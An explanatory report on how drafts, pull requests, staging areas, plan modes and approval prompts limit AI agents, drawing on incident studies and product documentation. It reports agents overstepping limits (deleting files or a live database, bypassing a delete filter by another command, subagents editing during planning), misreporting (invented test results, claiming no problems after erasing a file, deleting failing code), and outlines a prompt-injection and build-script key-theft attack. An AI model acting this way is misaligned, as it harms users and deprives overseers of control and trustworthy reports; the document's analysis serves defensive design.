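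## How do drafts, pull requests and staging areas hold changes back?

Drafts hold back emails, pull requests hold back changes to code, and staging areas hold back changes to ordinary files, much as tracked changes hold back edits to a document. They differ in how strictly they enforce approval. A mail server may reject an agent's attempt to skip it, or the only safeguard may be a sentence in the agent's instructions.

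### Drafts

When the contract assistant drafts a reply for the manager, its software requests that her mail service save it in the Drafts folder. Sending the message takes a separate request. The mail service accepts only the kinds of request that she allowed when she connected her account, so if she didn't allow sending, it rejects the request even if the model tries to send the message.

In Outlook, an app with the Mail.ReadWrite permission can create, read, update and delete messages, but Microsoft specifies that this does "not include permission to send mail". Sending requires a separate permission, Mail.Send. A developer can therefore build an assistant that can write drafts but can't send them.

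Such an assistant can still do damage. With the same permission, it could delete the supplier's renewal notice or alter a draft that the manager wrote herself and plans to send.

Gmail has no permission that covers drafts alone. Google describes the permission for drafts as "Manage drafts and send emails", so an assistant that only writes drafts in Gmail also has permission to send them. It doesn't send them because its developer hasn't given the model a tool for sending.

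Anthropic's *Gmail*, a page about the connector that links its assistant Claude to a mailbox, lists tools for creating drafts, sending, replying and forwarding. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks for approval before sending. In Auto mode, it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". On business plans, the account's owners decide whether members can turn off the approval requests for sending.

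Anthropic has loosened these limits over time. It once described the connector as read-only, so Claude couldn't create a draft. In a later version of the documentation, Anthropic described sending with approval and didn't mention Auto mode. Someone who connected a mailbox because Claude couldn't send from it would need to check the settings again.

### Branches and pull requests

Programmers keep unfinished changes on a branch, a separate version of the code that they can later merge into the main one. Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent from the code-sharing site GitHub, also makes its changes on a branch. It runs on GitHub's own machines.

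Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the date format on her company's invoices. The agent normally gets a new branch and can upload changes only there. The invoices keep the old format because the live program is built from the main branch. The developer can look at the diff, ask for corrections and open a pull request when she is satisfied.

GitHub doesn't let the agent approve or merge its pull request, or mark a draft as ready for review. These limits apply to the agent's credentials, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. If someone hid the instruction "merge this immediately" in a bug report, the agent might try to follow it, but it couldn't merge the pull request.

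The developer who requested the work can't approve the pull request either. Many teams require approval from someone other than the author, and a developer who could approve code she had told an agent to write could satisfy that rule by herself. When the agent starts work on a schedule, GitHub attributes the pull request to whoever set up the schedule, and that person can't approve it. If the team has no approval rule, though, the developer can usually merge the agent's work alone. The restriction also doesn't ensure that reviewers read the pull request carefully.

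Code can also have effects before anyone merges it. Many projects have workflows, which are programs that automatically test new code, and some have access to passwords for other services. By default, GitHub doesn't run these workflows on the agent's code until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". A project can turn off this approval requirement.

These protections depend on the agent having its own limited credentials. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs with her privileges. If she can push changes directly to the main branch, the agent probably can too, and then nothing forces it to use a separate branch.

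### Staging areas for files

Many programmers rely on Git, the version-control system behind pull requests, to restore the last saved version of a file if an agent ruins it. Git can only restore files it tracks. It doesn't track files outside the project or files the programmer has told it to ignore, which often contain passwords. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

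*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents damage or leak files and presents a staging area meant to prevent this. The title refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without asking for approval.

The researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, where users report faults in software. The others came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

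The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved agents writing to files, for example by replacing real content with placeholders. Another 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project, where Git would not have recorded it.

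The study covers only coding agents, and it can't be used to estimate how often they cause harm, because people report incidents such as a wiped drive but don't report sessions where nothing goes wrong. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, more than any other tool, but this is little evidence of which tool is safest because we don't know how many people use each one.

The staging area, YoloFS, is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent opens a file to change it, YoloFS makes a copy for the agent to edit. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. The agent can therefore build on its own changes without altering the real files. For example, it can edit a program and then run the new version.

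At the end, the user gets a list of the files the agent has added, modified, deleted or renamed. She can then commit the changes to the real files or abort the session, which discards them. The agent can't do either, because the operating system rejects commit and abort requests from it.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.

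Staging can't stop an agent from reading a file. Once an agent has read a password, it may pass it on, and discarding the agent's changes won't prevent that. So YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places, and it denies access if she doesn't answer in time. She can turn her answer into a standing rule for that file or folder.

### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool for tidying code also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed the unexpected changes and restored the earlier snapshot in 8 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for damage.

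In the other 3 tasks, Claude Code accepted the changes. One script copied a program's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. The real files were still intact, and Zhong and colleagues count these cases as correctable by a user.

But no users took part in the test. A script answered the permission prompts, and nobody reviewed the staged changes. A deletion that looks normal to the agent may also look normal to a busy developer. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a damaged file was easier to spot than it would be in a much larger project.

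The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Average number of times the user had to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

The last column doesn't include the final review that YoloFS adds. If the user reviewed the changes after every task, the figure for YoloFS could rise to as much as 1.4, more than for Claude Code alone. YoloFS saves the user time only if she reviews the results of many commands at once.

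### Which limits can an agent get around?

Some limits work even if the model ignores them, while others consist of a request to the model.

| Limit | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An Outlook assistant can draft but not send | Microsoft's mail service | Someone grants the sending permission |
| Claude asks before sending from Gmail | Anthropic's software | The user chooses Auto mode and the check misses a risky email |
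| Copilot cloud agent can't merge its pull request | GitHub | A person merges it without reading it |
| YoloFS keeps changes away from the real files | The operating system | The user commits them without reading the list |
| A coding tool blocks the usual delete command | A filter that reads the command's text | The agent deletes the file with a different command |
| An instruction file says "never delete files" | Nothing outside the model | The model doesn't follow the instruction |

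Instruction files are common in coding tools. Claude Code, for example, reads CLAUDE.md, where a developer can write rules in ordinary English. Wang and colleagues point out that the model must interpret and apply these rules itself, which they consider "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

That is a little harsh, because a model that usually follows instructions will cause fewer accidents. But in 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model didn't follow the user's instructions. Sometimes it acknowledged the rule and then ignored it. In other cases the tool had shortened a long session to make room and removed the rule from the model's working text, so a model that was better at following instructions wouldn't have solved the problem.

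Filters are more reliable than instructions, but some changes still get through. If a tool blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, an agent can still delete a file with one line of Python. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, since agents often try another way to finish a task when a command fails.

### What happens before the proposal exists

An agent may do a lot before it proposes anything. To draft the cancellation letter, the contract assistant might ask two other suppliers for quotes, buy a credit report on one of them, and upload the current contract to a translation website. The manager can delete the draft, but the suppliers already know she is looking, her company has paid for the report, and the website has a copy of the contract.

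Similarly, in July 2025, the agent in Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that let the agent write to live systems during a development task.

Testing code is a common source of such effects, because the agent has to run a program to find out whether it works. Zhong and colleagues describe an attack that uses `cargo build`, the standard command for building programs written in Rust. Applied to the invoice example, with an agent on the developer's own laptop, it might go like this:

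1. The agent changes one line so that invoices show the date in the right format.
2. It runs `cargo build` to check that the program still builds.
3. The command also runs a script belonging to an outside library that the program already uses. An attacker has tampered with this library.
4. The script reads the developer's SSH key, a file that lets her log in to the company's servers, and sends it to the attacker. It also adds a line to a settings file so that the attacker's code runs whenever she opens a terminal.
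5. The build succeeds, and the agent opens a pull request with the one-line date fix.

The pull request is harmless. The reviewer could study it closely and find nothing wrong, because the library was already part of the project and the altered settings file is outside the project. Rejecting the pull request wouldn't help, since the attacker already has the key.

A permission prompt before step 2 would have shown the developer only an ordinary build command. YoloFS would have prompted her before the script read the key, and it would have kept the altered settings file in the staging area, where she could reject it.

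Copilot cloud agent would have run the build in a sandbox, an isolated environment on GitHub's machines, where the developer's personal key isn't stored. GitHub also restricts the agent's internet access. The script could still have read any passwords the team had made available in the sandbox for testing.

YoloFS controls access to files, but not what a program sends over the internet. Suppose the invoice program's tests send real emails because the test settings contain the live mail server. YoloFS would stage every file the tests changed, but customers would still receive the test invoices. Cutting off the network would prevent this, and Codex can run in a container without network access. But the build may then fail because it can't download the libraries it needs. Wang and colleagues call this kind of default safe but obstructive.

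### Preview before, undo after

If an agent is nearly always right, undoing its mistakes takes less of the user's time than previewing every change. But some changes can't be undone.

| What the agent did | What the user can restore | What she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote a file that has a backup | The old file | Changes made since the backup |
| Deleted a file that has no backup | Usually nothing | The file |
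| Changed the live invoice program | The old code | Invoices it has already sent |
| Sent an email | Nothing, though she can send a correction | What the recipient has read |
| Leaked a password | Security from then on, by replacing the password | Whatever the thief has already copied |
| Leaked a contract | Nothing | Its confidentiality |

Some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected showed whether the user could recover. Of these cases, 31% were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss). People are more likely to report severe losses, so ordinary mistakes are probably easier to undo than these figures suggest.

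A preview is therefore most valuable for sending, publishing, paying and sharing secrets. For edits to a file with a reliable backup, the agent can often make the change and let the user reverse it. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, or the command that destroys the file may destroy the backup too.

Undo also depends on someone noticing the mistake, and there may be nothing to prompt the user to look. With a preview, the agent stops and she has to decide, even if she does so carelessly.

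In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Security researchers reported the cases where users remained unaware, which typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys. The true share of unaware users is probably larger, because people don't report harm they haven't noticed.

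The agent often won't tell her either. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Just after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred.

A change gets harder to undo with time, even when a backup exists. If the developer discovers on Friday that the agent damaged a file on Monday, restoring her whole disk to Monday's state would also erase the work she has done since. She has to find the affected files and restore them individually, then check whether any of her later work relied on the damaged versions.

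Some damage looks like progress. An agent that can't fix a faulty piece of code may delete it, which also removes the error messages. The developer sees a program that runs without errors and may not notice that a feature is gone until a customer asks for it.

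## What does approving an agent's plan settle?

A user sees an agent's plan before the agent has done most of the work, whereas drafts, pull requests and staging areas hold back work that is already done. Several coding tools have a plan mode, in which the agent may read and plan but is meant to change nothing until the user approves the plan.

### From request to execution

Suppose a developer wants her company's invoice program to identify customers by email address instead of customer number. The agent has to migrate the database, which means moving the customer records into a new structure without losing any.

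Users can turn on plan mode themselves. Cursor's *Plan mode*, a help page for a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the shortcut as Shift+Tab. Some agents can also enter the mode on their own. According to *Plan Mode* (2026) from the AI company xAI, its coding agent can do so without asking permission when a task looks ambiguous. The data company Snowflake has its agent ask before switching, as its *Agent mode and Plan mode* explains. An agent that enters plan mode uninvited does little harm, because it gives up abilities, but there is a risk when it leaves the mode and regains them.

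The agent then explores. For the migration, it reads the invoice program to find every place that uses the customer number. It may ask clarifying questions, such as whether old invoices should keep showing that number. Then it writes a plan. In Snowflake's tool, a plan typically has three to eight steps, along with the agent's findings, a way to verify the result and the most important files. Here the steps might be:

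1. Back up the customer database.
2. Create a new customer table in which every email address must be unique.
3. Copy all 8,000 customers into the new table.
4. Switch the invoice program to the new table.
5. Delete the old table.

The developer can now change the plan or refuse it. Cursor and Snowflake save the plan as a file that she can edit directly. In xAI's tool, she can comment on individual lines, request changes, or quit.

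If the user is satisfied with the plan, she approves it. In Cursor and Snowflake, she does this by clicking "Build". Snowflake's software then returns the agent to its normal mode, adds the plan file to the model's input and starts carrying out the steps in order.

That click gives the agent back all its usual tools, including ones that the five steps don't need. The plan is only text that the model reads, so it doesn't block the agent from editing a file that the plan never mentioned. Ordinary permission prompts may still catch such an edit, but some users turn them off. In xAI's tool, a user who has chosen to approve everything automatically still has to review the plan, but automatic approval resumes as soon as plan mode ends, so the plan may be the only thing she approves.

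### What keeps the agent from making changes early?

AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, enforces the limit in software. In plan mode, the agent can use read-only tools and four others, which let it enter the mode, write the plan, keep a to-do list and ask to leave. The software rejects every other tool call, and the agent can't leave until a person confirms. The agent has a separate tool for writing the plan because a general writing tool would let it write anywhere.

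The shell, which lets an agent run operating system commands, is harder to restrict because the same tool can list files or delete them. AgentScope allows or blocks tools by name alone, so it blocks the shell by default. If a developer unblocks the shell to let the agent investigate more freely, the only remaining limit on shell commands is an instruction to the model to keep them read-only.

In plan mode, Snowflake says, its agent can run read-only commands, such as listing files, and read-only database queries, but it can't install software or change a table. xAI blocks the editing tools but leaves the shell under its usual permissions, and warns that a shell command can still write to a file. Google's command-line agent also loses some of its tools in plan mode (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*).

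An agent that can't edit files during planning could still have a subagent edit them. Both AgentScope and xAI let the main agent start subagents while it plans, and the subagents don't inherit the ban on editing.

Claude Code's plan mode relied much more on the model's cooperation, at least in December 2025, when the programmer Armin Ronacher examined its prompt in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025). He found that the file-writing tools were still present, though he had assumed that the tools became read-only, and the agent apparently used one to edit its own plan. The main difference in plan mode was a short instruction to edit nothing except the plan file, with recurring reminders. He found no other enforcement.

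Anthropic's undated page *SDK Permissions* conflicts with this, stating that in plan mode Claude "can only use read-only tools". The details have since changed, and Anthropic's later documentation describes checks outside the model that send some actions to a developer-written approval function and others to an automated classifier. It also states that Anthropic normally protects certain files from automatic approval, but not in plan-mode sessions that the user started with the option to bypass all permissions.

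### When step 3 proves impossible

The developer approves the migration plan. The agent backs up the database, creates the new table and starts copying. Partway through, the database rejects a record because its email address is already in the table. 240 customers share an email address with another customer, mostly branches of the same firm whose invoices all go to one accounts department. Step 3 can't succeed while step 2 requires unique addresses.

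Better exploration might have revealed the duplicate addresses. Counting them takes one read-only query, which Snowflake's plan mode would allow. But an agent that plans from the program's code, or from a test database with ten invented customers, won't find the duplicates until it runs the real migration.

What the agent should do next depends on what the developer agreed to.

| If she approved | At step 3, the agent should | She still decides |
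|---|---|---|
| The goal | Find another way to reach it, and report the change | Whether the result is acceptable |
| The method | Stop copying and propose a revised plan | How to treat customers who share an address |
| Each listed action | Stop, and do nothing that isn't on the list | Everything that happens next |

Treating approval as consent to the goal saves the user the most time, but the plan has to state the goal. The same five steps could serve two different purposes. If the user wants customers to log in with their email address, the agent could keep the customer numbers and let several branches share a login. If she wants to get rid of customer numbers because two systems assign them differently, that solution is useless.

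If she approved the method, the agent can still solve small problems by itself, such as by copying the records in batches if the connection keeps timing out. Dropping the rule about unique addresses would change how the program identifies customers, so the agent has to ask for her approval first.

An agent that treats approval as consent to each listed action could do great damage if it follows the list literally, even though this reading sounds the most cautious. Steps 4 and 5 are still possible after step 3 fails, so the agent could skip step 3, switch the program to an incomplete table and then delete the complete one. She approved those steps on the assumption that step 3 would work, so her consent to them should lapse when it doesn't.

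For this migration, consent to the method is the most sensible default, with a separate approval before the old table is deleted. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach in a Microsoft research prototype for web browsing, coding and file tasks. After each action, a lead agent judges whether the plan still works. If it doesn't, the system revises the plan and asks the user to approve the new version. Cursor has a Revert button for unwanted results, but it rolls back files and wouldn't restore a table deleted from a live database.

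Vague plans hide this kind of decision. If step 3 had been "Migrate the customer data and handle edge cases", the agent could have merged the 240 customers into their parent firms without departing from the plan. The developer would have approved the merge without knowing that anyone shared an address.

The prompt that Ronacher examined calls for a plan "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively", which is hard to balance. It also calls for only the recommended approach, so a developer wouldn't learn from the plan that the agent had considered keeping customer numbers. In a user study of Magentic-UI, five of the 12 participants found plans wordy or complained that single steps combined several ideas.

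Some plans also change after the user has read them. In JetBrains' coding agent Junie, the plan is a "living design document" that changes with the requirements during a session (JetBrains' *Plan Mode*). These updates keep the plan accurate, but approval only settles anything if the user can tell which version she approved.

### Do agents keep to their plans?

Agents also depart from plans that would have worked. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix. The researchers ran the agent with four models and eight variations, including one with no plan.

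The researchers scored each run on the share of phases the agent carried out, the share it did in the right order, and whether it added other kinds of work. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three. In one run, the agent found the code, changed it and submitted the fix without writing any test. It would score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a total of about 0.63, which seems high for an agent that skipped half the plan. The score also doesn't measure how well the agent did each phase, so a worthless test counts as much as a good one.

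Models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small did the phases in order but added work that wasn't in the plan. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often omitted phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when the problem was easy and to follow the plan more closely when it was hard. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often did it anyway, apparently because they had learned that routine in training. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by an average of 13%.

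Some departures from the plan were sensible. In a few cases, an agent that followed the standard plan wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its fix to satisfy that test. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. But all four models solved fewer problems overall without the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved every model's success rate, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as a session gets longer.

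These were general routines that the researchers put in the agent's instructions. No user had approved them, and the models were modest even by 2026 standards. The runs show that an agent may not follow a plan in its input, but they can't show how often current agents depart from a specific plan that someone has approved.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) examined how coding agents follow the instruction files that developers keep in their projects. The failures were mostly concentrated in particular instructions that agents almost never followed, rather than spread across all of them. If the same holds for plans, an agent that skips a planned backup once will probably skip it again, and a developer who finds one omission should look for the same one in earlier work.

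Skipped steps are hard to notice afterwards. For example, a successful migration looks the same whether or not the agent made a backup first. Progress displays help only if they are accurate, and Magentic-UI's progress bar relies on the lead agent's own judgment of when a step is complete.

### The Plan-Then-Execute study

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest of these user studies, covers everyday tasks instead of coding. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed results from 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks or produced unusually poor plans. Each participant did six tasks with an assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation.

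The researchers varied whether participants could edit the assistant's plan and whether they could control its execution. Participants who could edit the plan could add, delete, split or rewrite steps. Those who could control execution saw each action before it happened and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. For the others, execution was automatic. The combinations made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

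The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5 and compared the assistant's actions with a correct sequence. A result could still count as correct if the assistant took harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan and the execution to produce a correct outcome. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or a correct execution, or distrusted a lower-rated plan or an incorrect execution.

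The last four columns of the table give the share of correct results, depending on which stages the participants took part in.

| Task | Rating of the original plan | Neither | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
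| Set and change alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchanges. The original plan put both transactions in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. Some participants noticed this and split the step. Participants who could only supervise the execution couldn't add the missing action, because the plan was already fixed.

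Editing lowered average plan ratings in all three tasks that started with a perfect plan, and also in the repair task. In the alarm task, the worse plans led to significantly fewer correct results.

To test the effect of involvement in execution, He and colleagues left out cases where editing had lowered the plan's rating. Average accuracy was then highest, at 58%, when participants were involved in both planning and execution, but the improvement was significant only for the trip to Japan. In that task, the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some participants corrected it. More than three-quarters of the supervised trips still went wrong.

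Taking part in either stage didn't make people better at judging which plans to trust. In all four groups, their trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time. Trusting every plan would have given the same result, since three of the six were good. Among participants who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the flawed plans. One participant who could edit wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Taking part also increased people's mental load and reduced their confidence.

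The measure of trust is a little unfair to the participants. The credit card plan had a flaw, but it led to the correct result 78% of the time without user involvement, so trusting it was reasonable. The trip plan had a perfect rating but failed 94% of the time. Across all groups, 235 of 717 executions that began with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result, mostly because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

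He and colleagues had predicted that involvement in each stage would improve both trust calibration and performance, but the results supported none of the four predictions. The study can't separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality, because the three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot had rated as riskier. Participants also had no money of their own at stake, only a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and correct result.

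The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than the models in current agents. A current agent would probably do most of these tasks correctly, so the accuracy figures are out of date. Better models also write tidier lists of steps, and people's tendency to trust a tidy list may have changed less than the models' accuracy.

### Changing the plan during the work

Participants in that study couldn't return to the plan once execution had started. Newer interfaces allow this.

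In Magentic-UI, the user edits the plan or asks for changes in a chat, then presses a button to accept it. After that, she can still interrupt the agent, take over its browser, or change the remaining steps. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people use Magentic-UI for three simultaneous tasks: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices.

Participants often edited the plans before the work began, usually to add personal preferences, and several thought the agent followed plans faithfully. The agent handled changes during the work less reliably, and three participants were disappointed that it didn't incorporate theirs. Three also found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change. This second approval is irritating when the agent has understood the request, but it gives the user a chance to catch a misunderstanding.

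In a separate test, a language model played the user. The agent solved 30.3% of a set of research questions alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about each task. But besides reviewing plans, the simulated user helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) goes further in mixing planning with execution. It puts an agent's plan inside a researcher's document, where she can assign each step to herself or the agent. She can run one step at a time, correct its output, and rewrite the later steps in response. If an edit makes the rest of the plan incoherent, the system replaces it.

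In a lab study, 16 researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface with the same underlying agent. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than chat, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, but ratings of ease of use and general usefulness didn't differ significantly. Several ran one step at a time so that an early error wouldn't spoil later steps. Two checked the list of papers the agent had found before letting it continue.

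Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, especially strategic decisions and close reading. One participant took on a project's main innovation personally because nobody had done it before, "so I don't trust the agent".

Because the chat interface had no editable plan, the comparison can't show whether people benefited from approving a plan in advance or from changing it later. Mistakes in the tasks were also easy to undo. A researcher who dislikes the result of a literature search can delete it and search again. In the migration, running one step at a time would help at step 3, but going back after step 5 would require a working backup.

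### What an early decision is worth

A plan is useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop. The agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one. She can correct the plan in a few seconds, before the agent spends several minutes on the wrong site. Similarly, a developer who remembers that branches share email addresses could reject step 2 of the migration before any records move.

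The plan also lets her correct that mistake without reading any code. Once the agent has rewritten the invoice program around email addresses, the mistake may be spread over dozens of files, and fixing it would mean discarding most of the work.

But many errors arise after she reads the plan. In the study by He and colleagues, the trip plan was fine, but the assistant then chose the wrong itinerary, so studying the plan for longer wouldn't have helped. If she uses her limited attention on the plan, she may have less left for the stage where the mistake happens.

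Mozannar and colleagues list closer agreement on a plan as one reason the user can monitor its execution less closely. Less monitoring is reasonable for the pizza order if the agent still asks before paying, but not when a plausible plan is the only evidence that the agent will do the work correctly. One of their participants noticed the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site, which defeated the purpose, but let it continue, saying "I'm just gonna trust it".

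Before the agent deletes the old customer table, the developer can ask it to count the records in both tables and restore the backup to a test database. If the new table has 7,760 customers instead of 8,000, she'll know not to approve step 5, however sensible it looked in the plan.

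## How much should one approval cover?

The unit of approval is the amount of work that one decision covers, and designers can choose from several sizes. An approved plan covers a whole task, while a permission prompt usually covers a single command.

Suppose the manager asks her contract assistant to find suppliers the company no longer uses and cancel their contracts. The job takes 60 steps. In 54 of them, the assistant reads emails and contracts or updates a spreadsheet. In the other six, it sends a cancellation letter.

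| Unit of approval | What she can still stop when the assistant asks | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | That action and everything after it | The steps she has approved so far |
| Each type of action, once per session | All six letters, but only when the first one comes up | Every step before the first letter |
| Risky actions only | The letter on her screen and any later ones | The reading and spreadsheet changes up to that point |
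| A checkpoint every 20 steps | The steps after the checkpoint | The last 20 steps, including any letters among them |
| The whole plan | Everything in the plan | Only the reading the assistant did to write it |
| The finished batch | Whatever the assistant held back, such as unsent letters | All the other work |

A reviewer can cover the whole job with one approval of either the plan or the finished batch of letters, but only the batch lets her read the letters first. Regular checkpoints are good for catching a misunderstanding, but they often catch a bad letter too late because it may have been sent ten steps earlier.

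### What agents ask, and what the user can answer

In most production systems with runtime approval, each approval covers a single command or call, according to Wang and colleagues. Broader approvals are less common. The coding agent Devin requests approval for its plan and later for its pull request. IsolateGPT, a research system, groups related actions into one decision.

Small, frequent prompts also tend to give the user the least information. Many show only the text of a command, and some request permission without giving any context. Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays, such as diffs and plans, came with larger, rarer decisions. They used public documentation up to April 2026, and one researcher classified most of the material while another spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong or out of date.

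Systems also differ in the responses they let a reviewer give. Suppose one of the six letters gives the wrong end date for a contract. If the manager can only allow or deny the letter, as in ChatGPT's Actions feature, she has to deny it and explain the problem somewhere else. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers offer a third option, editing the action before approving it, so she could correct the date and send the letter.

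Devin and Microsoft's Agent Framework let the user attach comments. A comment takes longer than an edit because the agent has to try again, but it can fix more. If the assistant took every end date from the original contracts instead of the renewals, one comment could correct all six letters, while an edit corrects only the letter she is editing. An edit can also leave other work inconsistent, such as a spreadsheet that still lists the old date.

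Production systems most commonly let users allow or deny an action, with an option to remember the choice. With that option, approving one action can also approve every later action of the same type.

### Sixty prompts or six

The manager could be asked to approve all 60 steps or only the six letters. Let n be the number of steps she is asked to approve, q the probability that a step is harmful, and d the probability that she catches a harmful one. A step is harmful and gets past her with probability q(1 − d). If the steps are independent, at least one harmful step gets through with probability 1 − (1 − q(1 − d))^n.

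The inputs in this table are assumptions, including that she skims the sixty prompts and reads the six carefully, and that all the risk is in the six letters.

| What she approves | n | q | d | At least one harmful step gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 60 | 1% | 17% | 39% |
| Only the letters | 6 | 10% | 60% | 22% |

In both cases the assistant attempts 0.6 harmful steps on average. With no review, the probability would be 45% to 47%, so sixty hurried approvals reduce it very little.

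The whole improvement comes from her reading more carefully when she is asked less often. If she still caught only 17% of harmful steps with six prompts, the result would be 41%. If she could catch 60% across all sixty prompts, it would be 21%.

It also helps only if the assistant asks about the right steps. Suppose the assistant sorts them badly, so that some of the risk is in the 54 steps it takes without asking. The average number of harmful steps stays at 0.6, and she still catches 60% of the ones she sees.

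| Share of the risk in the six steps she sees | At least one harmful step gets through |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 28% | 39% |
| 10% | 43% |

The last row shows what she would get if the assistant picked six steps at random. Below about 28%, she is safer with sixty prompts she hardly reads.

That leaves a lot of room for bad sorting, but the calculation treats every harmful step as equally bad. If one of the unseen steps pays a £50,000 invoice to the wrong company, it matters little that the others were harmless. The calculation also leaves out harm that builds up over several steps that each look fine alone.

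### Sorting by reversibility and impact

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. Updating a note in a supplier spreadsheet is easy to undo and hardly matters. Accepting a meeting invitation is awkward to take back, but the damage is small. Changing every price in an online shop takes a minute to reverse, but customers may order at the wrong prices in the meantime. Cancelling a contract is hard to reverse and can do serious damage.

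In the "Approval Gate" design, software checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then a list of permitted ones. Anything on neither list goes to a person. If a developer forgets to list a harmless action, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, but a dangerous action can go ahead without approval if the developer permits too broad a category. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

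Approving actions by type of tool is often too coarse, since the same tool can send an email to a colleague or a cancellation letter. Scale also matters. Moving one file to the wrong folder is easy to reverse, but moving 8,000 files without recording where they came from may not be.

According to OpenAI's system card for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, the agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it requires the user to watch while it works. It refuses some high-risk tasks.

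Watching works best when the agent's mistakes are visible before they take effect. If the agent is filling in a long form, the user can notice a wrong account number before it submits the form. But the agent may send an email before she can react, so a confirmation protects her better in that case.

Asking the user only about actions the system judges risky has worked well in at least one controlled test, where the research system RTBAS prevented all targeted attacks with a 2% loss in usefulness. Wang and colleagues say that no production system has adopted this method, but they describe Codex as approximating it. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox without asking and prompts the user when a command needs to reach outside it.

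Wang and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing reduced the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, which would turn sixty prompts into about ten. But a sandbox boundary only roughly separates safe actions from risky ones. An agent could delete a week of unsaved work without leaving the sandbox.

### When should an agent stop to check?

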